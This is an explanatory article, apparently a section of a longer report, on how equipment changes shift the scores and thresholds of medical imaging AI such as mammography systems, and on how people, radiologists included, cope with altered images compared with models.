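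Kheiron finally set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. A woman whose mammograms scored 0.35 would be recalled under the old software but not under the new. The researchers tested these thresholds on 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used to set them:

| Reader | Recalls per 1,000 women | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 483 | 6.6 |
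| Mia, separate thresholds | 130 | 6.1 |
| First human reader | 54 | 5.7 |

The new thresholds would have missed 21 cancers that the preset threshold caught, but they would have spared 16,033 women a recall. The recall rate of 13.0% was still above the 9% that the NHS accepts for two human readers with a third to settle disagreements. The researchers reported one AUC for both software versions, so the evidence that Mia's ranking stayed stable after the upgrade is indirect. With suitable thresholds, Mia still found 91% of the cancers.

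Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* how an upgrade can change images so much. A mammography detector records a much wider range of brightness than the eye can distinguish. The manufacturer's software compresses this range, adjusts the contrast, and may sharpen the image or remove noise. This processing can make the edges of tumours and harmless cysts look more alike, or make ordinary tissue resemble the specks of calcium that sometimes indicate cancer. Manufacturers keep their methods private, several versions are in use at once, and some suppliers adjust the settings to suit local preferences. Knowing the manufacturer, or even the name of the machine, is therefore not enough to tell whether a threshold will suit its images.

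### Other systems and other machines

Google's mammography system had a similar problem with the same Hologic model. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services, most of them from 2015 and 2016. Overall it did well, flagging 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women compared with the first reader's 7.5, and recalling 65 women per 1,000 compared with 55. These cancers include some that the service found only later. But the system recalled 109 per 1,000 of the 4,692 women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, and 63 per 1,000 of the 77,840 imaged on an older Hologic model. With groups this large, chance is an unlikely explanation, though the women in them may have differed.

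The team then ran the system live at two London services from November 2023 to February 2024, without showing its results to the people making the decisions. They had set the thresholds using the older images. After about two weeks the system was recalling far more women than the first reader, so they raised the thresholds.

| Service | Google's system, before (per 1,000) | First reader, before | Google's system, after | First reader, after |
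|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 38 | 67 | 47 |
| 2 | 123 | 53 | 100 | 47 |

The goal was to keep the system's recall rate within 20 women per 1,000 of the first reader's. Service 1 narrowly met it, and service 2 missed it by a wide margin.

The AUC, calculated per breast, was 0.98 on both the old and the live images. The live study included only 73 cancers, so a drop of 0.01 or 0.02 could have gone unnoticed, but a small drop in ranking accuracy couldn't have caused such a large rise in recalls.

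It is less certain that the machines caused the higher recall rate. Kelly and colleagues write that changes in machine type doubled the rate, but their direct comparison of the two Hologic models shows a rise of about 70%. The live results also came about seven years after most of the images used to set the thresholds. In that time the services bought new machines, human readers became more cautious about recalling healthy women, and the mix of cases changed. The Aberdeen upgrade is much better evidence that equipment alone can move scores past a threshold.

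A change of machine can also lower the scores, which is more dangerous because the system then misses cancers. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, a commercial system that gives scores from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. They first chose one threshold for all machines that maximised the sum of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy women not flagged), then did the same for each machine separately.

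| Machine | Median score | Flagged at shared threshold of 23 | Screen-detected cancers flagged | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Screen-detected cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 60 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 18 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 18 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 21 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 25 of 33 |

With the shared threshold, the system would have missed 12 of the 33 cancers that human readers found on the Philips machine. An executive at iCAD, which makes the system, said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

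Blum and colleagues conclude that the system performed poorly on the Philips machine even with its own threshold, and suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for AI. This may be too pessimistic. The Philips threshold flagged a smaller share of women than the other two, and a lower one might have caught more of the eight missed cancers. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips, 86.8% for GE and 87.7% for Siemens, and 33 cancers are too few to establish such a small difference. They also chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which makes all three look a little better than they would on new patients.

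In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems with thresholds set on images from a different manufacturer's machines. When they set a threshold on Swedish images from GE machines and applied it to images from Philips machines, false positives rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. Applying a threshold set on Philips images to GE images reduced the number of cancers detected by 13% to 33%.

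The Swedish systems therefore tended to score Philips images higher relative to GE images, while the Swiss one scored them lower. The Philips machines in the two countries may have been different models, but the AI systems probably contributed too. A programme can't take a correction for its make of machine and apply it to any AI system.

### Slides that change class

In all these breast-screening comparisons, each machine imaged different women. Thiringer and colleagues avoided this problem by scanning the same pathology slides on five scanners. They trained classifiers on about 800 breast-cancer cases from an American archive and used them to predict five properties of the rescanned tumours, including grade and whether they were positive for HER2, a protein that helps determine treatment.

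AUC stayed largely steady across scanners while the predicted probabilities changed. The main exception was tumour grade, for which most models had a slightly lower AUC on the lower-magnification Grundium scanner. When the team plotted each slide's probabilities on one scanner against those on another, most pairs of scanners showed a systematic difference. The two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model agreed almost perfectly, as they had in the embeddings.

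To see whether this changed decisions, the team treated the five scanners as five raters and calculated Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The values ranged from about 0.4 for HER2 with the model Phikon-v2 to 0.85 for the oestrogen receptor with CONCHv1.5.

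About 8.8% of the tumours were HER2-positive. If a classifier calls that share of slides positive on every scanner, a kappa of 0.4 means that a slide called positive on one scanner has only about a 45% chance of being called positive on another. Two scanners would agree on about 90% of slides overall, but most of that agreement would be on negative slides, and they would agree on 84% (0.912² + 0.088²) by chance alone.

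A laboratory that replaced its scanner could therefore give many patients a different result from the same piece of tissue, even if an evaluation based on AUC showed no problem. CONCH and CONCHv1.5 gave the most consistent results on four of the five tasks but were not among the most accurate models, so choosing a model may involve a trade-off between consistency and accuracy.

### When accuracy itself collapses

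A new threshold can help only if the model still ranks cases well. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, describe a case in which the classification itself broke down. They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of each of 15 existing image models to sort white blood cells into five types. The training images, from the Acevedo collection, all came from one type of automated microscope. They then tested the classifiers on three other collections, including one photographed with a smartphone attached to a microscope.

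Macro-F1 (the average F1 over the five cell types) was between 0.98 and 0.997 on held-out images from Acevedo and between 0.25 and 0.70 on the other collections. The paper reports a loss of 34% to 72%, but its scores for individual models imply a range of 29% to 75%. DinoBloom-L, a model built for blood cells, ranked first on Acevedo but tenth of 15 on the collection that Sharma and Tapadiva describe as the most shifted.

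The classifiers were also much too confident. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose from 0.004 to 0.35. A classifier that was 90% confident on average but right only 55% of the time would have an error of 0.35.

This is worse than what happened in Aberdeen because rescaling the outputs cannot fix it. The two larger DinoBloom models recognised only 16% to 20% of lymphocytes and misclassified most of them as neutrophils. Dividing a classifier's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities can make it less confident. When Sharma and Tapadiva chose that constant using the correct labels for the new images, calibration error fell to 0.07. But the division doesn't change which cell type is most probable, so a lymphocyte given a probability of 0.8 of being a neutrophil and 0.1 of being a lymphocyte would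 still be labelled a neutrophil.

The error is also harder to notice. A clinic soon realises something is wrong if its AI system flags half the women for recall. But if a blood sample has 60 neutrophils and 30 lymphocytes among 100 cells, and the classifier labels 80% of the lymphocytes as neutrophils, the laboratory gets a count of 84 neutrophils and 6 lymphocytes. This seriously wrong count comes in the usual form and with high confidence.

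It is unclear how much of the collapse came from the microscopes, since the collections also differ in their staining, laboratories and patients. Simulated changes of stain didn't reproduce the failure in DinoBloom, which is some evidence that stain colour wasn't the main cause. The scores on Acevedo may also be slightly inflated, because cells from the same patient could appear in both training and test images. DinoBloom failed even though its developers had included all three of the other collections in its original training. The classifier on top, however, had learned from Acevedo alone.

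### Where models transferred well

Mia had done well on several makes of machine. Sharma, Ng, James and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, tested version 2.0 on 275,900 past screening examinations from Britain and Hungary, taken on Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto machines. Kheiron had fixed the thresholds in advance, using data from other patients. At the three British centres, each with a different make of machine, specificity was between 89.2% and 89.9%, so Mia flagged 101 to 108 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with 473 for nearly the same version in Aberdeen.

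Specificity in Hungary was 96.1%. The researchers attribute this to regional differences, but they can't rule out the machines as a cause, because only the Hungarian sites used IMS Giotto. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, although an outside company carried out the main statistical analysis.

The contrast with Aberdeen suggests that training on several manufacturers' images is not enough to make a threshold work at other sites. Both studies included Hologic machines, but Aberdeen's were a newer model than the one Kheiron had calibrated on. The threshold probably worked in the larger study because it suited the models and software versions at those sites.

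Chest X-rays provide an older example of successful transfer. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested, without further tuning, eight models that other groups had developed on X-rays from Stanford's hospital. For one test, a physician used a phone to photograph 668 X-rays on an ordinary monitor, at slightly different angles and sometimes with glare. The team scored the models by the correlation between their yes-or-no answers and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

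The average score fell from 0.570 on the original X-rays to 0.534 on the photographs. Radiologists scored 0.568 on the originals, and three of the eight models did significantly worse than that on the photographs. The radiologists didn't read the photographs, so the test doesn't show whether they would have coped better with them than the models did.

The other test used 420 X-rays from the NIH, and here radiologists read the same images as the models. The models averaged 0.578 and the radiologists 0.537, and no model was significantly worse than the radiologists. For enlarged hearts, the models scored much lower on the NIH images than on Stanford's, 0.517 against 0.643. The radiologists also scored lower, 0.492 against 0.566, so the NIH cases were probably harder, and the models' lower score isn't clear evidence of a failure to transfer.

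Testing Andrew Ng's claim about radiologists requires this comparison, and the result doesn't support the claim. Ng co-wrote the paper, which appeared in the same month as the panel discussion. But the NIH is a major research hospital, so the test provides little evidence about the older hospital with an older machine that Ng described in the longer version of his remarks.

Ranking held up in most of the mammography, chest X-ray and pathology tests, perhaps because the models had enough training to recognise disease despite moderate changes in the image. Thresholds often failed unless someone had set them on images from similar machines and software. This distinction between ranking and thresholds is more useful than variety in the training data, which doesn't neatly separate the successes from the failures. The blood-cell classifiers learned from one source and failed, but the chest X-ray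 models did well after training on images from one hospital. Mia was trained on images from four manufacturers and still needed new thresholds.

### Why drift is hard to see

Even a system that starts with a good threshold can drift, meaning its performance changes as the machines or patients change. Drift is hard to measure in screening programmes because so few of the women screened have cancer. A service the size of Aberdeen's screens about 18,600 women a year and finds about 150 cancers, or 12 or 13 a month. If an AI system's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss about one more cancer a month, which is less than the monthly numbers vary by chance alone.

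Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, which they equate with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the rate in their own live study, 7.9 cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many cancers would take about 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. Aberdeen would need at least a year to collect those examinations, and cancers missed by both the AI system and the human readers might not be found until the next screening round, three years later.

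The recall rate gives a much faster warning, because it doesn't require knowing who has cancer. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to use statistical process control, a manufacturing method that flags results outside a normal range for investigation. Suppose an AI system normally recalls 11% of women and reads 1,000 examinations a month. The standard error is √(0.11 × 0.89/1,000), or about 1 percentage point, so a range of three standard errors either side runs from 8% to 14%. The monthly rates in Aberdeen after the upgrade were all 23.8% or higher, so each would have triggered an investigation.

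But the recall rate can stay the same while the system gets worse. A system that flags 130 of 1,000 women and catches seven of eight cancers before an upgrade could still flag 130 afterwards but catch only five. The recall rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the AI system. Comparing it with the human readers' rate helps, but their rate may also change with new equipment. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* reports that recalls at first screens in New South Wales rose from 102 to 130 per 1,000 after the switch.

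While people read every image, they will catch some of the cancers that the AI system misses, but this running check ends if the system works alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which lists new imaging hardware among the causes of drift, suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI has called normal.

The same method would work slowly in breast screening. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women a month, eight of them have cancer, and the AI system misses 10% of the cancers. If radiologists check a random 5% of the women it clears, they will find a missed cancer about once every two years, or about once a year if the system starts missing twice as many. By the time that difference was clear, the system would have missed dozens of cancers.

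Hospitals often do less than this. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring of radiology AI as often manual and reactive, relying on things like informal complaints and occasional audits.

### Rules for changed equipment

Checking for a shift when the equipment changes is easier than waiting for it to show up in the results. Image headers usually record the machine and its software version, so a program could warn the clinic on the day of an upgrade. However, Goldring and colleagues caution that manufacturers fill in some fields inconsistently and keep some information in their own private fields.

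British rules already require equipment checks. *Guidance notes for equipment evaluation and protocol for user evaluation*, which the government updated in November 2025, requires a technical and a practical evaluation of new machines and significant upgrades before the NHS screening programme uses them. Under the guidelines in *Breast screening*, a medical physics expert must also advise on equipment choice and quality testing.

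Passing such tests doesn't guarantee that an AI system will work properly. The Aberdeen machines all met NHS quality standards, and the human readers did as well after the upgrade as before. An evaluation would have revealed the problem only if it had tested Mia on images from an upgraded machine.

The AI system has to meet separate requirements. The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises the government on screening, treats AI as a modification of the screening test in its *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, and anyone proposing such a modification must supply evidence for it. But evidence from before an upgrade may no longer apply afterwards. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* raises this problem for purchasing, because a programme buys a specific version of an AI system, calibrated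 for specific hardware, and both the version and the calibration are likely to change during the contract.

One way around this is to stop changing the machines. When the Aberdeen service used a newer version of Mia in 2023, it paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines for the length of the study. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kheiron had advised recalibrating Mia first, but there wasn't time and the approval process was too slow, so the team used thresholds from the earlier data.

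Mia flagged 14.6% of the 10,889 women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. That difference is too large to be sampling error alone. The team suggests that recall rates varied naturally or that the machines' software changed before the study began. The new version of Mia is another possible cause. The imperfect threshold did little harm, because people reviewed every case that Mia alone had flagged before recalling anyone. They recalled 55 of these 1,345 women and found 11 cancers that the two human readers had missed.

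A pause of several months is practical for a study, but a screening service can't refuse upgrades for years. De Vries and colleagues suggest monitoring AI with realistic breast phantoms, artificial objects that imitate breast tissue. A clinic could image the same phantom before and after an upgrade without exposing any woman to extra radiation. Before screening anyone with the new software, the clinic would know whether the AI system's score for the phantom had changed. The phantom would have to resemble a breast closely enough for the system to respond as it would to a real one, and a few phantoms could not represent the full variety of breasts and cancers.

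## How people transfer to altered inputs

People recognise some badly degraded pictures at once, without practice, but other changes, including some that remove no information, slow them down until they have had a lot of practice. So the common impression that people cope with altered images and models don't, which Ng's remark about radiologists fits, is only partly right about people.

### Tiny pictures and familiar faces

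In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked six people to sort 585 colour photographs into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens, forests and streets. The photographs came in five resolutions, from 8 by 8 to 256 by 256 pixels. The team enlarged the small ones smoothly, so that people saw a blur rather than a grid of squares.

For people who saw colour pictures, accuracy was only 7% lower at 32 by 32 pixels than at 256 by 256, although the small pictures had one sixty-fourth as many pixels. Accuracy fell quickly at lower resolutions. Six other people, who saw grey versions, needed about 64 by 64 pixels. The two groups needed roughly similar amounts of data, since a 32-pixel colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers and a 64-pixel grey one of 4,096.

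People seem to recognise objects in low-resolution images partly by using the surroundings. Torralba (2009), in *How many pixels make an image?*, found that people could name four or five objects in a 32-pixel scene with 80% accuracy, even though some of those objects were unrecognisable when cut out of the picture. A grey smudge on a desk is probably a computer monitor, but if somebody had put a microwave oven there instead, a person looking at the tiny picture would probably still report a monitor. A model that clicks where a button usually is has the same weakness.

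In another of Torralba and colleagues' experiments, four people looked for cars in photographs shrunk to 32 pixels on the shorter side. They missed about 10% of the cars, but did better than the best programs from a 2006 competition, which used the full-size photographs. Those programs are long obsolete, so we can infer little from the result about today's models. It does show that the tiny pictures contained enough information to find most cars.

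People are good at recognising blurred faces, as long as they know the person. Sinha, Balas and colleagues (2006), in *Face Recognition by Humans*, describe an experiment in which people recognised more than half of a set of familiar faces blurred to the equivalent of 7 by 10 pixels. Accuracy stopped improving at 19 by 27 pixels. In another experiment, squashing photographs of celebrities to a quarter of their width made no difference to recognition.

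People are much worse at recognising strangers. They are poor at matching two different photographs of an unfamiliar person, and they recognise colleagues in low-quality surveillance video much better than they recognise people they have rarely met. Even police officers with long forensic experience do badly with such video unless they know the person in it. People's skill with blurred faces evidently comes from experience with particular faces rather than from a general ability to undo blur.

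Sinha and colleagues also note that reversing the contrast of a photograph, as in a film negative, makes faces much harder to recognise. The reversal loses no information, because subtracting every pixel value from 255 gives the negative and doing so again restores the original. The difficulty is therefore a human failure to transfer in the same sense as a model's failure on an enlarged image.

### Upside-down and mirrored text

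Reading provides some of the best evidence on how people learn to deal with a changed format. Fluent readers recognise an "a" in many typefaces, although an unfamiliar or difficult typeface can slow them down. Pittrich and Schroeder (2022), in *Reading vertically and horizontally mirrored text*, report that lowering the contrast of text typically lengthens reading times by 5% to 20%, while rotating letters by more than 60 degrees, in alternating directions, lengthens them by about 300%.

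Studies show that people identify single letters about equally well at any angle, but common experience is that upside-down text is much harder to read (Koriat and Norman, 1989). Reading involves more than identifying letters one by one, and the rest of the skill transfers less well to rotated text.

In *The recognition of geometrically transformed text* (1968), Kolers timed 32 students as they read pages of about 310 words aloud. Some pages were normal and others had one of seven transformations. In the simplest, the whole page was upside down. In inverted text, each line was flipped top to bottom, so the letters were upside down but the words still ran from left to right. Mirrored text ran from right to left. The other four transformations combined reversed letters with normal or transformed text. After two days of practice, each student read one page of every kind on each of eight days.

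Pittrich and Schroeder report that students in Kolers's work read normal text at 220 words a minute, text with each letter mirrored left to right at about 100, and text with each letter flipped top to bottom at about 50. At those speeds, a 310-word page would take 1.4, 3.1 and 6.2 minutes. The students already knew the language and the alphabet, and a mirror would have made any flipped page readable, so the extra time came entirely from the unfamiliar format.

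The reading time T fell with practice roughly as

T = kD⁻ᵃ

where D is the number of days, k is the time on the first day and a measures how quickly the reader improves. For normal text, a was 0.03, which means that times fell by only about 6% over the eight days. Inverted text improved most, with an a of 0.30, or a fall of about 46%.

The students' performance with one change was a poor guide to their performance with two. Upside-down pages and pages with reversed letters were the two easiest kinds after normal text, but pages with both changes were the hardest of all. Reversing the letters made some other transformed pages easier.

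Kolers also tested whether the difficulty comes from the shapes on the page or from how they differ from what the reader is used to. English runs from left to right and Hebrew from right to left, so upside-down English has the same geometry as inverted Hebrew, with characters that are upside down, face left and run leftward. Readers of English found upside-down pages easier than inverted ones. If this geometry made reading easier, readers of Hebrew should have found inverted pages easier. Instead, six Hebrew readers also found upside-down pages easier. The difficulty seems to come from the change from familiar text.

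However, six readers is a small group, and another result isn't fully consistent with theirs. Eight Israeli graduate students who read transformed English found inverted text easier than upside-down text. Kolers had no firm explanation for this.

### A hundred pages of practice

With enough practice, people can read inverted text almost as fast as normal text. Kolers (1975), in *Memorial consequences of automatized encoding*, had 12 students read as many as 160 inverted pages, and their speed approached that for normal text. According to *Pattern Learning*, an extract from a textbook by Colin Ware, a page took about 15 minutes at first and 2 minutes after more than 100 pages. The starting time is much longer than the six minutes implied by the earlier speeds, perhaps because the earlier group had already practised for two days or because the pages differed.

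Most of the improvement came early. If reading time followed the same kind of curve as before and fell from 15 minutes on the first page to 2 on the hundredth, each doubling of the number of pages read cut it by about 26%. The second page would then have taken nearly four minutes less than the first, and the hundredth only about 40 seconds less than the fiftieth.

In *Reading a year later*, Kolers (1976) tested six students 13 to 15 months after they had learned to read inverted text. They read pages from the earlier sessions faster than new pages, so part of what they had learned was tied to particular pages. A model can similarly do better on its training examples than on new ones, which is a reason to test both practised readers and trained models on new material.

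Pittrich and Schroeder tracked the eyes of 30 adults reading 144 German sentences with normal or flipped letters. Flipping the letters slowed reading more for long words than for short ones, which suggests that the readers were working through each word letter by letter. They also seemed to recheck words, especially uncommon ones. Every reader still scored above 84% on accuracy, so the flipping mainly affected speed. A model that does a fixed amount of computation for each image can't take longer over a harder one, so any difficulty has to show up in its answers.

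Letters also show that ignoring every change of orientation would be a mistake. Flipping a chair left to right is an input shift, because the right answer is still "chair", but the same flip changes the answer for some letters, such as by turning "b" into "d". *Mirror invariance dies hard during letter processing by dyslexic college students* explains that learning to read conflicts with the visual system's original tendency to treat mirror images as the same object. Readers and models both have to learn when a flip changes the answer.

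### Practice that carries over and practice that doesn't

Practice in one setting sometimes improves people's performance in another, but sometimes it barely helps. In Karni and Sagi's influential *Where practice makes perfect in texture discrimination* (1991), people practised spotting a small group of slanted lines among horizontal ones in a display that appeared very briefly. They improved a great deal, but mainly in the part of the visual field where they had practised. The improvement also depended on the orientation of the background lines, and little of it carried over from the trained eye to the other.

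The failure of visual training to transfer to new locations looked like a limit of the early visual system, where cells respond to a small area and a particular orientation. *Complete transfer of perceptual learning across retinal locations enabled by double training*, by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2008), weakened this explanation. They trained people to judge contrast in one place and to do an unrelated task, such as judging orientation, in another. The improvement in judging contrast then transferred completely to the second place. So whether the skill transferred depended partly on the training. If only the cells serving the first place had changed, it is hard to see how practising a different task in the second would have helped.

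Reading exercises for people with damaged vision give similarly mixed results. In *Vertical and horizontal reading training in patients with hemianopia*, people who had lost half of their visual field trained on single lines of text on a screen. Their reading improved specifically in the orientation they had practised, but the benefit carried over from the screen to printed paragraphs, a change that matters more in daily life.

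In *Training peripheral vision to read*, 14 people practised reading with the edge of their visual field, using letters 2.5 degrees tall. The skill transferred to letters 1 degree tall, which all of them read at least 45% faster after training. They still read the small letters more slowly than the large ones, as they had before training.

### The same pictures for people and networks

Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested people and three well-known convolutional networks on the same pictures, which came from 16 everyday categories such as cars and dogs and were distorted in 12 ways. People were more accurate than the networks on nearly all the distortions. As the pictures became harder to recognise, the people and the networks made increasingly different mistakes.

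The team then trained networks on distorted pictures. The networks became more accurate than people on the distortion they had trained on, but the training did not help them with other distortions, even ones that people find similar. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. Both look like television static, but networks trained on either one did very badly on the other.

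By 2021, models with much more training data had caught up with people in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models beat the people on most sets. They still made substantially different mistakes from people, although training on 10 to 1,000 times as many images often made their mistakes more like people's. Most models tended to make the same mistakes as each other.

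The measure of similarity is a form of kappa, which the pathology study above also used to compare scanners. Suppose a person and a model each recognise 80% of a set of pictures. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so their results would match on 68%. If their results actually match on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. The person and the model would have the same accuracy but often get different pictures wrong.

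Two things limit what the accuracy result shows. A collection of hundreds of millions of web images probably includes blurred photographs, drawings and grey pictures, so some of the alterations may not have been new to the best models. People also saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, which makes the comparison with a network that processes an image once reasonable, but doesn't show what people can do when they have time to look.

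Neither study includes current models, so the two can't show how large the gaps are now. Even a model with high average accuracy can make strange errors on individual inputs. For example, one-pixel changes that a person would hardly notice flipped the answers of vision-language models.

People can also change their answers suddenly after a small change to a picture. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) showed ever smaller or blurrier pieces of ten pictures to about 14,000 people online. Nobody saw more than one piece of the same picture, so seeing a clearer piece could not help anyone recognise a worse one. The team looked for minimal images, which most people could recognise but which became unrecognisable when their size or resolution was cut by a further 20%.

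After that last step, the share of people who recognised the object fell by about 71 percentage points on average. For the computer models of the time, recognition of such pieces fell by only about 14 points. Ullman and colleagues argued that people use features and processes that the models lacked.

The comparison was flawed, though, because the researchers had chosen the image pieces at the exact point where people fail, and there was no reason for a model to fail at the same point. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the search using a network's answers to choose the pieces, and the network's performance also dropped suddenly. Sharp drops are therefore not unique to people, though people and networks may still have them on different images.

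### Radiologists and digital mammograms

The switch from film to digital mammography is a better test of Ng's claim than these experiments, none of which involved professionals reading the kind of image they work with every day. Radiologists kept reading thousands of images a week when the technology producing them suddenly changed.

*The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* compares about 1.5 million film screens with 1.2 million digital ones in New South Wales, Australia. The change initially appears to have made little difference.

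| Screens | Film, recalls per 1,000 | Digital, recalls per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| First screen | 102 | 130 |
| Later screens | 51.4 | 48.6 |

The recall rate for first screens rose by more than a quarter, but first screens made up only about 14% of the total, and a small fall in the rate for the other 86% offset most of the rise. Nearly all of the increase for first screens came from false positives, which rose from 95 to 120 per 1,000.

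It is hard to tell how much of this came from the change from film to digital machines. The film screens date from 2002 to 2010 and the digital ones from 2006 to 2016. During those years, the programme began screening more younger women, whose dense breast tissue makes false alarms more common. The analysis also left out more than 900,000 screens from computed radiography, an intermediate technology, and many others without complete follow-up.

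To allow for gradual changes like these, the researchers fitted a trend to the yearly rates before 2009, the main year of the switch, and looked for a jump from that trend. Recalls had been rising by 0.8 per 1,000 each year. At the switch they jumped by a further 8.0 per 1,000, or about 13%, and then fell by about 3 per 1,000 a year until they were back at the earlier level. A simple before-and-after comparison misses this jump because it averages the first years after the switch, when recalls were high, with the later years, when they were lower.

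About nine-tenths of the extra recalls were false positives. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, also rose by 0.75 per 1,000, from about 2.6, before declining. If the new images had simply let radiologists see more, interval cancers should have fallen. The researchers call the reason unclear, but suggest that radiologists need a period of learning after each change of technology. Digital images show both tumours and ordinary tissue more sharply, so structures that were faint on film may have looked suspicious.

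These estimates are rough, because the team fitted the trends to only 14 yearly rates. Anything else that changed suddenly around 2009 would also look like an effect of the new machines. The estimated jumps are 31.0 for first screens and 17.1 for later screens. These cannot both be right if the overall jump was 8.0, since the proportion of first screens hardly changed.

Fyall, Boggis and colleagues (2012), in *Changes in recall rate, biopsy rate and cancer detection*, found that the Greater Manchester screening programme had a recall rate of 3.6% with film and 4.7% with digital mammography. Recalls kept rising over two years after the programme had switched completely to digital. The readers may have needed longer than that to adjust to the images, or something else may have been pushing the rate up.

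*Comparison of recall, biopsy, and cancer detection rates* (Turnbull, Puri and colleagues, 2012) examined 128,544 screening episodes in Southern Derbyshire, from before and after readers began to view mammograms on screens in 2009. In both periods, the recall rate was 2.5% and readers found 8.5 cancers per 1,000 women. But this mainly tests the change from printed images to screens, because the programme had already been using some digital machines and printing their images, so the readers probably knew what digital mammograms looked like.

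### Exposure, compression and Ng's claim

Even on familiar equipment, the way a technician takes an image can affect how well both AI and radiologists perform. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) analysed 28,278 mammograms taken from 22,626 women between 2010 and 2019. It compared radiologists' readings with those of 11 AI models from a public competition and an ensemble model, which combines the outputs of several models. It considered seven factors for each image, including machine version, X-ray exposure, compression force and breast thickness.

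Differences in these factors were associated with changes of up to 10% in sensitivity and 5% in specificity, but they affected AI and radiologists differently. When exposure was one standard deviation higher, the ensemble's specificity was 4.5% lower, while radiologists' specificity did not clearly change. If that is 4.5 percentage points, the ensemble would have wrongly flagged about 45 more of every 1,000 healthy women. Higher compression had no clear effect on the ensemble but lowered radiologists' specificity by 1.3%.

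The settings may not have caused all of these differences, because technicians and machines adjust the exposure to suit the breast, and a thick or dense breast can be harder to read at any exposure. The study allowed for several clinical factors but couldn't randomly assign settings. The effects on sensitivity are less certain than those on specificity, because only 324 of the examinations led to a cancer diagnosis within a year.

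Ng's claim that a radiologist would do "just fine" at another hospital is too strong as a general rule. Radiologists' results vary with how technicians take images, and in New South Wales and Greater Manchester radiologists recalled more women after a major change of technology. They also did worse on some of the NIH chest X-rays, where the models on average did at least as well.

The claim holds up better for moderate changes. The first human reader in Aberdeen stayed fairly steady through the software upgrade that more than doubled Mia's recall rate. Even the switch from film to digital in New South Wales, a much larger change in the images, raised recalls by only about 13% at first. The services and the changes differed, so these figures can't measure exactly how much better radiologists cope. Still, none of the evidence on radiologists shows them failing as badly as Mia did at its preset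 threshold.

None of these studies followed the same radiologists to an older hospital with an older machine, the situation Ng described. A proper test would have radiologists and a model read images of the same patients from both the newer and older machines. It would also record the radiologists' results from the first day, to catch any early period of mistakes like the one in New South Wales.

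### Why people may have an advantage

One explanation for how well people handle altered inputs is that they have years of varied experience, which most models lack. People's failures fit this explanation quite well. They struggle with inverted text, which they rarely read, and they are much better at recognising friends than strangers in blurred images.

The number of images people have seen probably doesn't by itself explain why they recognize distorted pictures better than networks do. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 on distorted pictures. Even the four- to six-year-olds were more robust than networks trained on ImageNet. The team also estimated how many images the children had seen and concluded that the children had needed relatively little data compared with the networks.

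The kind of experience may matter more than the amount. A child walking towards a dog sees it grow larger within seconds, and the continuous movement shows that it is the same dog. Sinha and colleagues list evidence that people learn to recognise a face from different angles by linking views that follow each other in time. Pathology models normally get no such link between two scans of a slide. It is still uncertain how much of people's robustness comes from this kind of viewing.

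People also keep learning during a test or a job, while most models in use don't. Someone who misreads a word in an inverted sentence often notices because the sentence stops making sense, and can correct the mistake without a teacher. Radiologists can find out later which of the women they recalled had cancer. Comparing a radiologist who has used a new machine for a year with a model that has had no further training therefore tests learning as well as transfer. Models can also improve quickly with further training, as the document models did when given ten papers from a new publisher.

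Feedback is unlikely to explain the Aberdeen result, though. The first reader's recall rate did not jump after the upgrades as Mia's did, and feedback on cancers arrives too slowly to have prevented a jump.

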